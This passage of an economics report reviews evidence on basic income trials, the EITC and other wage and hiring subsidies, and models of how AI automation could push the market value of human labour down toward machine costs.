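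In the four pilots that paid at least 500 people, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. This average is more informative than the 0.8, though it includes a Los Angeles pilot that lost 55% of its sample. Two of the four paid much less than $1,000 a month. Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid 1,067 people $400 a month for nine months, and the evaluators found no significant effect on employment or hours. The Compton Pledge in California paid 695 households about $450 a month for two years, and their other income fell moderately.

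### A payment to a whole state

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, an annual dividend from a fund built from oil revenue. The dividend has usually exceeded $1,000 a person since 1996 and reached $2,072 in 2015. An average family gets about $3,900 a year.

No group of Alaskans goes without the dividend, so Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with an average of other states weighted to resemble it in the years before the payments began. They detected no effect on the share of people employed, which was 0.1 percentage points higher in their main estimate. The share in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. This increase could have come from full-time workers cutting their hours or from people taking part-time jobs when they would otherwise not have worked, and the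 data can't be used to distinguish between the two.

Jones and Marinescu think extra spending made up for a fall in people's willingness to work. They calculated from the Swedish lottery results that the dividend should have reduced employment by 1.7 points. They also calculated, from other studies of local spending, that residents who spent the dividend in local shops and restaurants should have created enough jobs to raise employment by 1.0 point. The net effect would be a fall of 0.7 points, which is still worse than what they observed. Their results by industry partly support the explanation, because work fell in industries that sell outside the state but changed little in those that serve local customers.

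Oil revenue pays for Alaska's dividend, so the dividend adds to residents' total spending power. A tax-funded basic income would take money from some residents to give to others, so it would probably create fewer local jobs per dollar.

### Why the findings differ

| Scheme | More money while out of work? | Does the payment shrink with earnings? | Does the estimate include local spending effects? |
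|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finland | No | No | No |
| Illinois and Texas | Yes | No | No |
| Germany | Yes | No | No |
| Alaska | Yes | No | Yes |

Payment size explains part of the variation. The Illinois and Texas payments were worth about 40% of household income, while the Alaskan dividend is a small part of most budgets. Size cannot explain all of the variation, since Corinth and Mayhew found no tendency for pilots with relatively larger payments to reduce employment more.

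The effect of cash on work also depends on what happens to people's other benefits. The organisers in Illinois and Texas excluded households that received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, so that the cash would not make them lose that support, and they helped to pass an Illinois law that protected several other benefits. The organisers in Germany also designed their trial so that it would not reduce recipients' benefits, according to an interview in UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth*. These trials therefore measured the effect of adding cash to existing support. They could not show whether people would work more if a basic income replaced a benefit that they lose when they take a job.

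Recipients also differed. Nearly all the Germans had jobs at the start, while the Finns were unemployed. In the average American pilot, 71% of participants were women, 74% had children and 53% had a job at the start. Corinth and Mayhew found somewhat larger falls in employment in pilots where more participants were married, perhaps because a spouse's income makes it easier to stop working.

Applying the 5% fall in hours to displaced workers is a guess, because none of these trials selected people who had just lost a well-paid occupation. A bookkeeper who used to earn $60,000 a year would find it harder to live on $12,000 than many of the participants in Illinois and Texas, who had lower incomes to begin with. The bookkeeper may also have savings, which would make it easier to work less, and a mortgage, which would make it harder.

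### What no trial has tested

A full UBI would be permanent, go to everyone and require higher taxes. Alaska's dividend is permanent and universal, but it is too small to live on and needs no new tax. The trials elsewhere lasted only a few years, and recipients knew they would end. Someone who gets payments for three years has good reason to keep a job they will need in the fourth, so these trials may understate how much a permanent UBI would reduce work. A temporary scheme that withdraws the payment as people earn could instead overstate the long-run reduction, because people may take time off while an hour of work brings in less than it will later.

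*Universal Basic Income* (Daruich and Fernández, 2024) uses a model of the American economy to estimate the long-run effects of a basic income. In the model, the government pays every adult the equivalent of $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars, on top of existing support, and raises taxes on labour income to cover the cost. The average marginal rate of these taxes rises by 28.6 percentage points at first and by about 35 points in the long run. The figures here come from the paper's 2022 revision.

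Hours of work eventually fall by about 21%, four times the fall in the Illinois and Texas trial. They fall by 23.4% among workers with only a high-school education and by 16.7% among college graduates. The capital stock shrinks by 26.9% and national output by 19.9%. After-tax income inequality falls by about half.

People in the model respond to a cash windfall about as strongly as real lottery winners do, so the large fall in work is not due to an exaggerated response to free money. Most of the additional fall comes from the taxes and their later effects. People work and save less, and parents invest less in their children's skills because higher taxes reduce what those skills will earn. This shrinks the tax base, so the government has to raise the tax rate again.

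Daruich and Fernández measure the harm as the percentage cut in consumption that would leave people equally worse off. Whether people lose or gain, and by how much, depends on a few assumptions.

| Assumption | People already adult | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 6% loss | 22% loss |
| Hours respond less strongly to pay | 2% loss | 12% loss |
| Children's skills do not depend on parents' spending | About the same loss | About half the loss |
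| Capital stock and interest rate stay fixed | Gain | Much smaller loss |
| Consumption taxes pay for the UBI | Average gain | Average gain |

The last row fits poorly with the published abstract, where Daruich and Fernández describe the finding of large losses as robust to other ways of funding a UBI. They attribute the gain in that row to the switch from taxing work to taxing consumption, and argue that the switch would do more good without the UBI. They may be right, but a government that wanted a UBI could still choose this tax. The model's most convincing result is that a large UBI funded by taxing wages would reduce work far more than the trials suggest.

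Daruich and Fernández also tried a version in which workers lose their jobs more often, as a rough stand-in for automation. In that version, the UBI did less harm to people who were already adults but more to later generations. The model was not designed to study automation, and it still funds the UBI by taxing wages. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect workers' share of income to fall sharply if AI can do every essential task, and recommend funding a UBI from taxes on capital. Taxing capital would avoid directly penalising work, but it could discourage saving in an economy like the one Daruich and Fernández modelled.

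### Is less work a loss?

Suppose a worker who earns $16 an hour before tax and keeps $12 decides to work one hour less a week because of a basic income. The worker gives up $12 for an hour of free time, which they must value at $12 or more, since they chose it. Other people lose the $4 in tax. By this accounting, the fall in output overstates the harm, and lost tax revenue is a more useful measure.

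Bernhard and colleagues estimated that the German state loses about €90 a month in revenue per recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, though the confidence interval includes zero. A €1,200 payment would therefore cost the state about €1,290. If American households lose 29 cents of other income per dollar received, as they did in Illinois and Texas, and that income is taxed at 40%, the government would lose about 12 cents in revenue per dollar paid. This leaves out the effect of the tax itself on work. A government would accept a loss of this size if it considered a dollar worth much more to a poor household than to the average taxpayer. Otherwise, the loss would be another reason to spend the money elsewhere.

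The American evidence mostly goes against the claim, often made by defenders of basic income, that people use the time freed by working less to look for a better job, care for relatives or study. In the Illinois and Texas trial, the largest share of that time went to leisure. Spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months, but people did not end up in better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents. Time spent on childcare did not rise either.

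*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents in the same trial spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. Younger participants may have studied more, though the payments had no significant effect on degrees overall. In Germany, the share of recipients in training or education rose by about 3 percentage points. Displaced workers who need a new occupation might be more likely to use the payments to study or train than people with steady jobs, but no trial has tested that.

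The remaining argument for the extra time is that people value it. OpenResearch, the organisation behind the American study, emphasises that the cash gave participants flexibility to deal with their own circumstances. Vivalt and colleagues likewise see the main benefits as greater choice and higher consumption. They also found that reported well-being improved in the first year but then returned to the level of the comparison group, which makes the gain harder to demonstrate.

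The argument about lost work also depends on whether there are jobs to fill. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, argues that discouraging work matters less if AI makes jobs scarce across the economy for a long time. If 100 people want work but employers will hire only 80, employers still fill 80 jobs when five people stop looking, and the other 95 have a better chance of being hired. But if employers are struggling to fill low-paid jobs, losing those five people leaves jobs vacant, and the output and tax revenue from those jobs are lost.

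## Do wage subsidies raise employment, and who keeps the money?

Wage subsidies have drawn some people into work, though probably fewer than the early American studies suggested. Workers do not keep all the money, because a subsidy that attracts more people to low-paid jobs lets employers pay less. Most of the evidence comes from the EITC, the annual US tax credit for low earners. In 2020 it paid a single parent with one child up to $3,584, and began to shrink once earnings passed $19,330.

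### Single mothers and the American tax credit

Adults without children get little or nothing from the EITC, so economists usually measure its effect by comparing single mothers with childless single women. If mothers' employment rises by 5 percentage points after an expansion of the credit and childless women's rises by 2, they attribute the other 3 points to the credit. Eissa and Liebman (1996) used this method to estimate that the 1986 expansion raised single mothers' employment by 2.8 points. Meyer and Rosenbaum (2001) put the combined effect of the 1986, 1990 and 1993 expansions at 7.2 points.

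Kleven (2019), in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, disputed this conclusion after studying every expansion since the credit began in 1975. Single mothers' labour force participation was about 14 percentage points below that of childless single women in both the late 1960s and the early 1990s, although Congress had introduced the credit and expanded it twice in between. The gap then closed in about five years.

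Those five years followed the large 1993 expansion of the credit, but welfare also became stricter and the economy boomed. Between 1992 and 1996, 38 states got permission to tighten cash welfare, for example with time limits and work requirements, and a federal law then tightened it nationally. Kleven attributes most of the rise in employment to welfare reform and the boom, partly because the rise was larger for mothers with more children. Relative to childless women, employment rose by about 10 percentage points for mothers of one child, 15 for mothers of two, 20 for mothers of three and almost 30 for mothers of four or more. The 1993 expansion was no larger for families with three or four children than for families with two, but bigger families had relied more on welfare. Mothers who could claim the credit but were unlikely to be on welfare did not increase their employment.

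Schanzenbach and Strain (2020), in *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, used the same national survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that every federal reform except the one in 2009 raised employment, four of the five in total. An extra $1,000 on the maximum credit raised employment among unmarried mothers with little education by 3.0 to 3.3 percentage points. They also reproduced Kleven's results by changing three of their analytical choices.

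| Choice | Schanzenbach and Strain | Kleven's 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared | High-school education or less | All levels of education |
| Who counts as employed | Anyone who worked during the year | Anyone who worked in the week before the survey |
| Business cycle | May affect mothers and childless women differently | No adjustment |

The first choice, including single mothers of all education levels, matters less than Schanzenbach and Strain suggest. They object that many educated women earn too much to qualify for the credit, which dilutes the effect. But in Kleven's data, 73% of all single mothers had earnings low enough for the credit, compared with 83% of the less educated. An effect of 3.0 points among the less educated would shrink only to about 2.6 among all single mothers.

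The second choice matters more. A mother who works for three months because of the credit counts as employed for the year but has only a one in four chance of being at work in any given week. The credit could therefore lead many more women to work at some point in the year while adding far fewer to the number at work each week. The weekly measure better reflects the amount of work done, although the annual one is closer to what the credit rewards.

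Kleven (2024) later adjusted for the business cycle and again found little effect outside 1993. The table gives estimates from that version, in percentage points over three years, with approximate 95% ranges.

| Reform | Worked last week, all single women | Worked during the year, women with lower predicted earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | +0.3 (−2.8 to 3.5) | +3.4 (−0.8 to 7.6) |
| 1986 | −0.7 (−2.7 to 1.3) | +2.2 (−0.6 to 5.1) |
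| 1990 | −0.4 (−2.4 to 1.6) | −3.6 (−6.5 to −0.7) |
| 1993 | +1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) | +5.4 (2.5 to 8.4) |
| 2009 | −3.0 (−5.2 to −0.8) | +0.4 (−4.4 to 5.3) |

The right-hand column uses choices closer to Schanzenbach and Strain's, as are most of its estimates. Neither column is entirely believable. A more generous credit for working mothers should not lower single mothers' employment by 3 points, so something else must have affected the comparison in 2009, perhaps the recession. Kleven also emphasises that about 500 estimates, from different reforms, samples and measures, centre on zero once the 1993 reform is left out. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because poor comparisons count as much as good ones.

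Both sides also looked separately at states that had not reformed welfare before 1996. Schanzenbach and Strain found that the 1993 expansion had strong effects there. Kleven's estimate was 1.0 point, with a range from −0.8 to 2.9, which does not rule out a useful effect.

The two sides give very different estimates of how much the credit raised employment in the 1990s. Schanzenbach and Strain calculate that it explains 83% of the relative rise in employment up to 1996 among less educated mothers of two. Kleven calculates 13% to 27% for all single mothers, using a participation elasticity of 0.25 to 0.5. The credit probably drew some single mothers into work, but the 1990s are a poor guide to how many, because the loss of welfare also pushed many of the same women into work. Kleven accepts that the two policies may have worked only in combination. If so, a wage subsidy that left existing benefits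 unchanged would raise employment less than the American experience suggests.

The National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026) agreed with the older view. It compared nine studies, all of which found that the credit raised unmarried mothers' employment, but it left out Kleven's paper. The elasticities ranged from 0.42 to 2.05, so even without that paper, the highest estimate was almost five times the lowest.

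Many people also did not know about the credit. Interviews in 1993 found almost no awareness among people who might qualify, and only 58% of low-income families in a 2002 survey had heard of it. People cannot respond to a payment they do not know about, so an hourly subsidy that appears in each pay cheque might have a larger effect. It would also avoid discouraging second earners from working. The EITC depends on household income, so a family can lose some of its credit when a second earner takes a job, and Eissa and Hoynes (2004) found that the expansions reduced work among married mothers.

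### Randomised trials

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project tested a much larger subsidy in the 1990s on about 5,700 single parents who had been on welfare for at least a year. Those in the programme group could claim the supplement for up to three years if they left welfare and worked at least 30 hours a week. The supplement paid half the gap between their earnings and a target of C$37,000 a year in British Columbia or C$30,000 in New Brunswick. A parent in British Columbia who earned C$15,000 therefore received another C$11,000.

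After a little more than a year, about 30% of the programme group worked full-time, roughly twice the share in the comparison group. The difference then shrank, partly because parents in the comparison group also found jobs, and Card and Hyslop (2005) found no lasting effect. One rule partly explains the early jump: parents who did not find a full-time job within 12 months lost the supplement for good. Kleven therefore interprets the results as evidence mainly about the timing of work, and less about whether a permanent subsidy would raise employment. Returning to work a year sooner could still be valuable for a displaced worker.

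Paycheck Plus is the closest thing to a trial of the EITC itself. It raised the maximum annual credit for low-income single adults without dependent children from about $500 to $2,000 for three years. *Boosting the Earned Income Tax Credit for Singles* (Miller, Katz and colleagues, 2018) evaluated the program in New York, where about 6,000 people joined the trial in 2013 and 2014. People who received a payment got about $1,400 on average. A second trial in Atlanta enrolled about 4,000 people.

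Employment in New York rose by 1.8 points, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes expanding the credit for this group. The rise came only in the second and third years, perhaps because people needed time to learn how the payment worked. The National Academies' review describes small effects for women and for more disadvantaged men, but the Heritage Foundation reports no effect on low-wage men, former prisoners or parents living apart from their children. The Atlanta trial found no significant effect on employment.

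New York City's *Paycheck Plus Pays Off for Low-Wage Workers* (2018) has a favourable title, but the trial's results were mixed, with no measurable effect on household income or on poverty overall. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that checks claims about policy trials, accused the evaluators of reporting the results selectively.

Paycheck Plus was also a weak test of a large wage subsidy. It added at most $1,500 a year to the existing credit, whereas the Glasner and Ozimek subsidy would pay $12,800 a year to a full-time worker earning $8 an hour. Given the trial's results, a small payment is unlikely to raise employment much, but nobody has tested a permanent payment of $12,800.

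### Why employers end up with some of the money

Workers do not necessarily keep all of a wage subsidy paid to them. Suppose 1,000 people work in a town's low-paid jobs at $10 an hour. Each extra dollar of total hourly pay would lead another 70 people to want these jobs, and each $1 fall in the wage would lead employers to hire another 30. If the state gives every worker $2 an hour, more people apply, and employers can fill their jobs for less. The wage falls to $8.60, where the number of people who want the jobs again matches the number of jobs. Workers take home $10.60, so they keep only 60 cents of the $2.

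| | No subsidy | $2 for every worker | $2 for half the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer pays | $10.00 | $8.60 | $9.30 |
| Subsidised worker receives | – | $10.60 | $11.30 |
| Unsubsidised worker receives | $10.00 | – | $9.30 |
| People employed | 1,000 | 1,042 | 1,021 |

If only half the workers qualify, the others lose 70 cents an hour, because they compete for the same jobs and get no subsidy to offset the lower wage. About 45 more people from the subsidised group work, but about 25 from the other group stop working. A study comparing the two groups would find a difference of 70 workers, although total employment rose by only 21. Studies that compare mothers with childless women can exaggerate the EITC's effect on total employment in the same way.

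In general, if *σ* is the percentage rise in labour supply when pay rises by 1%, and *δ* is the percentage rise in employers' demand for labour when the wage falls by 1%, employers' share of a small subsidy for all workers is

*σ* / (*σ* + *δ*)

In the example, *σ* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.3, so employers keep 70%.

*Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?* (Rothstein, 2010) simulated a small expansion of the EITC using a *δ* of 0.3, which came from studies of how wages changed after earlier expansions. Each extra dollar of spending raised women's after-tax incomes by 73 cents. An earlier version, *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?* (Rothstein, 2009), breaks this down into a gain of $1.07 for women with children, including what they earned by working more, and a loss of 34 cents for women without children. Employers gained 36 cents for each extra dollar of spending because wages fell. Of each dollar that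 went to single mothers, employers captured 55 cents.

A negative income tax raised women's incomes by $1.39 per dollar in the same simulation. Some women stopped working, so employers had to pay more to keep the others. This matters when comparing a wage subsidy with a basic income, because the fall in work that critics dislike also raises pay for people who stay in low-paid jobs. The model omits the taxes that fund either policy.

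Later estimates by Watson (2020) are more favourable to the EITC. Women's after-tax incomes rose by 78 to 93 cents per dollar, depending on how many indirect labour-market effects the model included. Rothstein's figures also depend heavily on *δ*, which measures how strongly employers' demand for labour responds to wages. If a 1% fall in wages led employers to hire 1% more labour instead of 0.3%, their share of the subsidy in the town would drop from 70% to about 41%. Employers who can easily use either people or machines might respond that strongly.

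Who keeps the money depends partly on how many people start work because of the credit. If Kleven is right that few do, *σ* is small and employers have little chance to cut wages. With a *σ* of 0.1 in the town, workers would keep $1.50 of the $2, but only 15 more people would work. If the older studies are right, the subsidy creates more jobs and workers keep less of it. An advocate who cites the older studies to show that the subsidy raises employment therefore cannot also assume that workers keep all of it.

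### When a wage cut costs the worker 20 cents

The Glasner and Ozimek schedule puts more downward pressure on wages than a flat $2 subsidy, because its subsidy rises by 80 cents for every dollar the wage falls. If an employer cuts the wage from $12 to $11, the employer saves a full dollar, but the worker loses only 20 cents and has little reason to quit or argue.

In the town where the wage starts at $10, this subsidy would push the wage down to the schedule's $7.25 floor. The state would then pay $7.00 an hour, rather than the $4.80 that a budget based on the old wage would assume. Workers would receive $14.25 an hour instead of $10, and employers would save $2.75 an hour. This estimate assumes straight-line responses, which are a crude guide to changes this large, but the wage would still reach the floor if an extra dollar of pay brought in only 20 more people instead of 70.

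Actual wages would probably fall more slowly. Employers rarely cut the pay of current staff, because cuts damage morale. They would more likely offer less to new hires and delay raises. Firms that compete for scarce workers would be less able to do either. The downward pressure on wages would be greatest where one employer dominates a town or where many displaced workers are applying for the same jobs.

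A legal minimum wage limits how far pay can fall. If it were $10 in the town, workers would take home $14.80 including the subsidy, and employers would keep none of the subsidy. The higher total pay would attract about 336 more applicants, but employers would have no reason to hire more than 1,000 people. In this simple market, a subsidy paid to workers creates jobs only by lowering the wage employers pay, so a minimum wage that lets workers keep the whole subsidy also prevents new jobs. The subsidy can still raise employment without a wage cut where employers have vacancies that nobody will take at the current wage.

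A minimum wage also changes the textbook result that a wage subsidy has the same effect whether the state pays it to the worker or the employer. If the minimum wage already leaves people looking for jobs, paying workers brings in more applicants, while paying employers makes it cheaper to hire the people already looking.

### Paying employers to hire

During the recession, from December 2008 to the end of 2009, France offered firms with fewer than ten employees a hiring credit that cut payroll taxes on new workers paid at or near the minimum wage. *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2019) found that the credit raised employment and did not affect wages. The paper attributes this success largely to the fact that firms did not expect the credit, that it was temporary, and that it covered jobs whose wages could not easily rise. Its simulations suggest that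 a permanent credit with flexible wages would cost far more for each job created. The French credit is therefore a better model for a sudden wave of layoffs than for a lasting fall in demand for workers.

The usual problem with a hiring subsidy is deadweight, meaning money spent on hires that employers would have made anyway. If the state pays $2,000 for each of 100 hires and employers would have made 80 of them without it, each of the 20 extra hires effectively costs the state $10,000. That doubles to $20,000 if ten of those 20 people take jobs that unsubsidised applicants would otherwise have got. Economists call this displacement, a different use of the word from job losses caused by technology.

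Sweden tried a longer-lasting subsidy when it roughly halved the payroll tax on young workers' employers, in two steps in 2007 and 2009. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) found that youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Young workers' take-home wages did not rise relative to those of slightly older workers, although the textbook account predicts that they would. Firms with many young employees expanded, made larger profits and raised pay for staff of all ages. Workers therefore received part of the money, but older employees could gain as much as the young workers the policy was meant to help.

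A Belgian reform shows how a subsidy can change which firms hire. Belgium permanently exempted new employers from payroll taxes on their first employee. In *Subsidy for the First Hires and Firm Performance*, Deng, Desiere and colleagues (2026) compared start-ups that hired their first worker just before the exemption began with those that did so just after. Those that hired after it began had fewer workers, lower output and lower profits, but were more likely to still be employers three years later. Deng and colleagues conclude that the exemption mainly drew in low-productivity firms. This is a poor result if the policy is meant to help promising start-ups grow, but less clearly a failure if it is meant to create jobs for people whom stronger firms will not hire. The study compares the performance of individual firms, so it does not measure the total number of jobs created.

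Subsidies for a specific group can make its members less likely to find work. In a trial in Dayton, Ohio, in 1980–1981, some welfare recipients received vouchers that promised a subsidy to any employer who hired them. *Are Targeted Wage Subsidies Harmful?* (Burtless, 1985) found that about 13% of the people with vouchers got jobs, compared with about 21% of those without. Burtless suggested that employers took the voucher as a sign that the applicant would be a poor worker, an effect known as stigma.

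Suppose a job pays $8 an hour and an employer expects a typical applicant's work to be worth $10, a gain of $2. A voucher pays the employer $3 an hour but leads the employer to expect the applicant's work to be worth only $6. The gain falls to $1, so the employer picks someone else. A voucher for people displaced by AI might carry less stigma, since employers can infer little about a worker who lost a job because a whole department closed. It could still make employers think that the person's skills are out of date. A subsidy that depends only on the hourly wage avoids the problem because every worker at that wage gets it, so the employer learns nothing new about the applicant.

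### Do the findings apply to displaced workers?

Most of the people in these studies were unlike an experienced bookkeeper who has lost a $30-an-hour job to AI. Single mothers respond to work incentives more than most other groups. The National Academies' review found the smallest responses among men and among women without children, who make up a large share of the workers AI could displace. The Canadian parents had all been on welfare for at least a year, and the people studied in Dayton were also on welfare.

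The EITC studies mainly measure whether people who were not working decide to start. Most displaced workers are already looking for a job, so the subsidy would mainly affect how soon they accept one that pays less than their old one. The bookkeeper may reject $12 an hour while hoping to return to $30, and it is unclear whether an extra $3.20 would change that. Trials of wage insurance, which ties the payment to the old wage, provide more direct evidence on this choice.

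Another difference is that single mothers entered work in the 1990s during a boom. The National Academies' review found no study that tested whether the EITC has a weaker effect in a downturn. A subsidy paid to workers cannot make up for a lack of vacancies unless wages fall enough for employers to create some. The French credit did raise employment in a recession, but it did so by lowering the cost of hiring.

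The evidence on who keeps the money probably applies better to workers displaced by AI, since the split depends more on competition for jobs than on a worker's history. If displaced office workers move into shops, kitchens and care homes, wages there could fall even without a subsidy. A payment for displaced workers alone would leave the cooks and carers already in those jobs with lower wages and no compensation. An hourly subsidy for all low-paid workers would protect them.

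## What does AI do to the market value of the lowest-paid worker's labour?

A wage subsidy helps only people whose work an employer will pay for. Economists have usually assumed that this includes nearly everyone who can work. AI may change that, because no employer will pay a person $12 for work that an AI system does for $5. There are good reasons in economic theory to think human labour will keep some value, but much weaker reasons to think people could live on what they earn from it.

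### The standard argument

The case for a wage subsidy usually rests on four premises.

- Everyone who is able to work adds something that an employer will pay for.
- The least productive worker's labour is worth less than an acceptable income, but well above zero.
- That gap keeps people out of work.
- A top-up from the state closes the gap.

Among advocates of wage subsidies, Glasner and Ozimek write that some people do not look for work because the only jobs open to them pay so badly. Cass expects a subsidy to draw such people into work, and expects employers, who keep part of the money, to create more jobs for less-skilled workers. Hoon and Phelps, in *Low-wage employment subsidies in a labor-turnover model of the "natural rate"*, put the argument into a formal model that ranks workers by productivity. In their model, a subsidy funded by a payroll tax raises employment at every level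 of productivity. Take-home pay rises for workers far below average productivity and falls for those at or above it.

The premise that the lowest-paid worker's labour is worth well above zero gets less attention. Phelps's wage subsidy schedule, as FEE described it, starts at $4 an hour, and Glasner and Ozimek's starts at $7.25, so neither covers someone whose labour is worth $1 an hour.

Economists often draw the argument as a graph, with the wage an employer would offer along the bottom and take-home income up the side. Suppose the least productive worker's labour is worth $8 an hour and an acceptable income is $16. If the state pays an unemployed person the equivalent of $16, anyone whose labour is worth between $8 and $16 does better without a job. A subsidy makes the line slope upward from $8, so these people gain by working. Below $8 the line is flat, so a person whose labour rose in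 value from $2 to $5 would gain nothing. Economists ignore this part of the graph because the only people there are the few who can hardly work at all.

If AI moved many people below $8, the flat part would matter a lot. EIG's *How to end low-wage work forever, Part 2*, which answers questions about the Glasner and Ozimek proposal, accepts that the subsidy does nothing unless the jobs exist and people take them.

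### When can a subsidy produce a job?

A simple test shows whether low pay is the binding constraint. A job exists when

min(*m*, *c*) − *h* ≥ max(*f*, *r* − *s*)

- *m* is what the worker adds per hour.
- *c* is what it would cost to get the same output from AI.
- *h* is the hourly cost of employing a person apart from the wage, such as payroll tax, insurance and supervision.
- *f* is the wage floor.
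- *r* is the worker's reservation wage.
- *s* is the subsidy, which the state pays to the worker.

The left-hand side is the most an employer will pay in wages, which is the lower of what the work brings in and what an AI system would cost for the same work. The right-hand side is the lowest wage that is both legal and acceptable to the worker. A subsidy lowers only *r* − *s*, so it can create a job only if *r* − *s* is what prevents the hire.

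The cost *c* includes computing, human review and expected corrections. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a firm gives a task to AI when these together cost no more than having a person do it. If computing for an hour's worth of bookkeeping costs $4 and a supervisor who earns $20 an hour spends six minutes checking the result, *c* is $6. Esposito and Zhang also assume that computing gets more expensive as firms use more of it, so widespread automation would push *c* back up somewhat.

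In the table, a kitchen porter and a bookkeeper are both out of work, for different reasons. Automating the porter's work requires a robot, which is expensive.

| | Kitchen porter | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour's work (*m*) | $11 | $30 |
| Cost of AI or a robot for the same output (*c*) | $25 | $6 |
| Non-wage cost (*h*) | $1 | $1 |
| Most an employer will pay | $10 | $5 |
| Wage floor (*f*) | $7.25 | $7.25 |
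| Reservation wage (*r*) | $14 | $14 |
| Outcome without a subsidy | No job | No job |
| Outcome with the Glasner and Ozimek subsidy | Job at $10, worker receives $14.80 | No job |

Low pay keeps the porter out of work. An employer would offer $10 an hour and the porter wants $14, so a subsidy of $4.80 more than covers the difference. The bookkeeper is out of work because of the cost of AI. Even a subsidy of $50 an hour paid to the bookkeeper would not help, because the most any employer will offer is $5 and the law requires $7.25. The state would have to lower the minimum wage or pay the subsidy to the employer. If the cost of AI, *c*, fell to 50 cents, the employer would turn the bookkeeper down even at a wage of zero, since employing a person costs $1 an hour before wages.

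The bookkeeper is as good at the job as before, and an hour of the work is still worth $30 to the firm at first. Once rival firms offer bookkeeping at the AI price, customers stop paying more than that, and *m* falls towards $6 too. From then on, the bookkeeper looks like any other worker with low productivity. Vacancies are a better guide than wages to whether people are out of work because pay is too low to accept or because AI is cheaper, since employers have openings they cannot fill in the first case and no openings in the second.

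### How AI could break the premises

AI could push more people below an acceptable income, reduce the market value of the lowest-paid worker's labour to almost nothing, or turn well-paid workers into low-paid ones. The table shows these three cases for an invented workforce of five people, with an acceptable income of $16 an hour. In every case the average value of an hour's work rises from $25 to $30, so output per person goes up.

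| Worker | Today | More people below $16 | Lowest value collapses | Order changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | $12 | $10 | $2 | $14 |
| Carer | $15 | $13 | $15 | $18 |
| Driver | $20 | $14 | $20 | $22 |
| Bookkeeper | $30 | $15 | $30 | $9 |
| Engineer | $48 | $98 | $83 | $87 |
| Hourly cost of the subsidy | $4.00 | $9.60 | $0.80 | $7.20 |

The last row applies the Glasner and Ozimek schedule and assumes that employers pay each person the full value of the work.

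When more workers' labour is worth less than $16, the subsidy still works as its advocates intend, but it costs more than twice as much. If the value of the cleaner's labour falls to $2, no employer can pay the wage floor, so the cleaner gets neither a job nor the subsidy. The cost to the state then drops by 80%, and a government that judged the scheme by its budget would wrongly conclude that it was working well.

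When the order changes, the subsidy reaches the bookkeeper and raises their $9 wage to $14.60, which is less than half their old wage. The subsidy depends only on the current wage, so a worker whose pay has fallen by $21 to $9 gets the same amount as one who has always earned $9. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that people with more skill and training lose more when AI takes over what they can do, because all of that training loses its value.

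Economists disagree about whether manual workers would be safer than cognitive workers. Growiec and colleagues think a shortage of machines for AI to operate could temporarily favour manual workers, because their work may take longer to automate. Korinek and Suh think progress in robotics will probably affect non-routine manual jobs in a similar way to cognitive ones. If a bookkeeper retrains as a cleaner and robots then become able to clean, the value of the bookkeeper's labour will first have fallen relative to manual work and then collapsed along with it.

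### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh ask what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do every task people can do. They divide all work into small tasks. Machines can do tasks up to a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. Producing anything takes a mixture of tasks, so cheap automation of simple tasks does not make up for a shortage of people to do the harder ones.

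Let *Φ* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. Labour earns more than capital as long as

*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*)

In the simulations, the capital stock (*K*) starts at 4.6, labour (*L*) is 1, and the share of tasks that are automated (*Φ*) starts at about 61%. Each automated task then gets about 7.6 units of capital, while each remaining task gets only about 2.6 units of labour. Because labour is scarcer per task than capital, it earns a premium. As automation increases, the same capital is spread over more tasks and the same labour over fewer. When 82% of tasks are automated, both kinds of task get 5.6 units and the premium disappears. Workers and machines are then interchangeable, and a worker earns only what a machine would earn in the same task.

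If today's wage is $20 an hour and the capital stock does not grow, their equations and starting values imply these wages:

| Share of tasks automated | Hourly wage |
|---|---|
| 61% | $20.00 |
| 70% | $16.61 |
| 80% | $8.89 |
| 82% or more | $7.13 |

Almost three-quarters of the fall in wages happens as automation rises from 70% to 82%, so a government watching wages would get little warning. The final wage is just below the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, but this is a coincidence, because Korinek and Suh chose their parameters to illustrate the theory. All workers are identical in this version of the model.

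Investment can prevent the fall, because more capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios in which people save and invest.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
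| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

The effect on wages depends mainly on whether people ever run out of tasks that only they can do. If they do, wages collapse however much the economy invests. Otherwise, wages keep rising as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks more slowly than capital can grow. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can eventually grow by 18% a year. This is a generous assumption, since output grows by only about 2% a year in their business-as-usual scenario. Within that limit, some automation is good for wages, which grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year.

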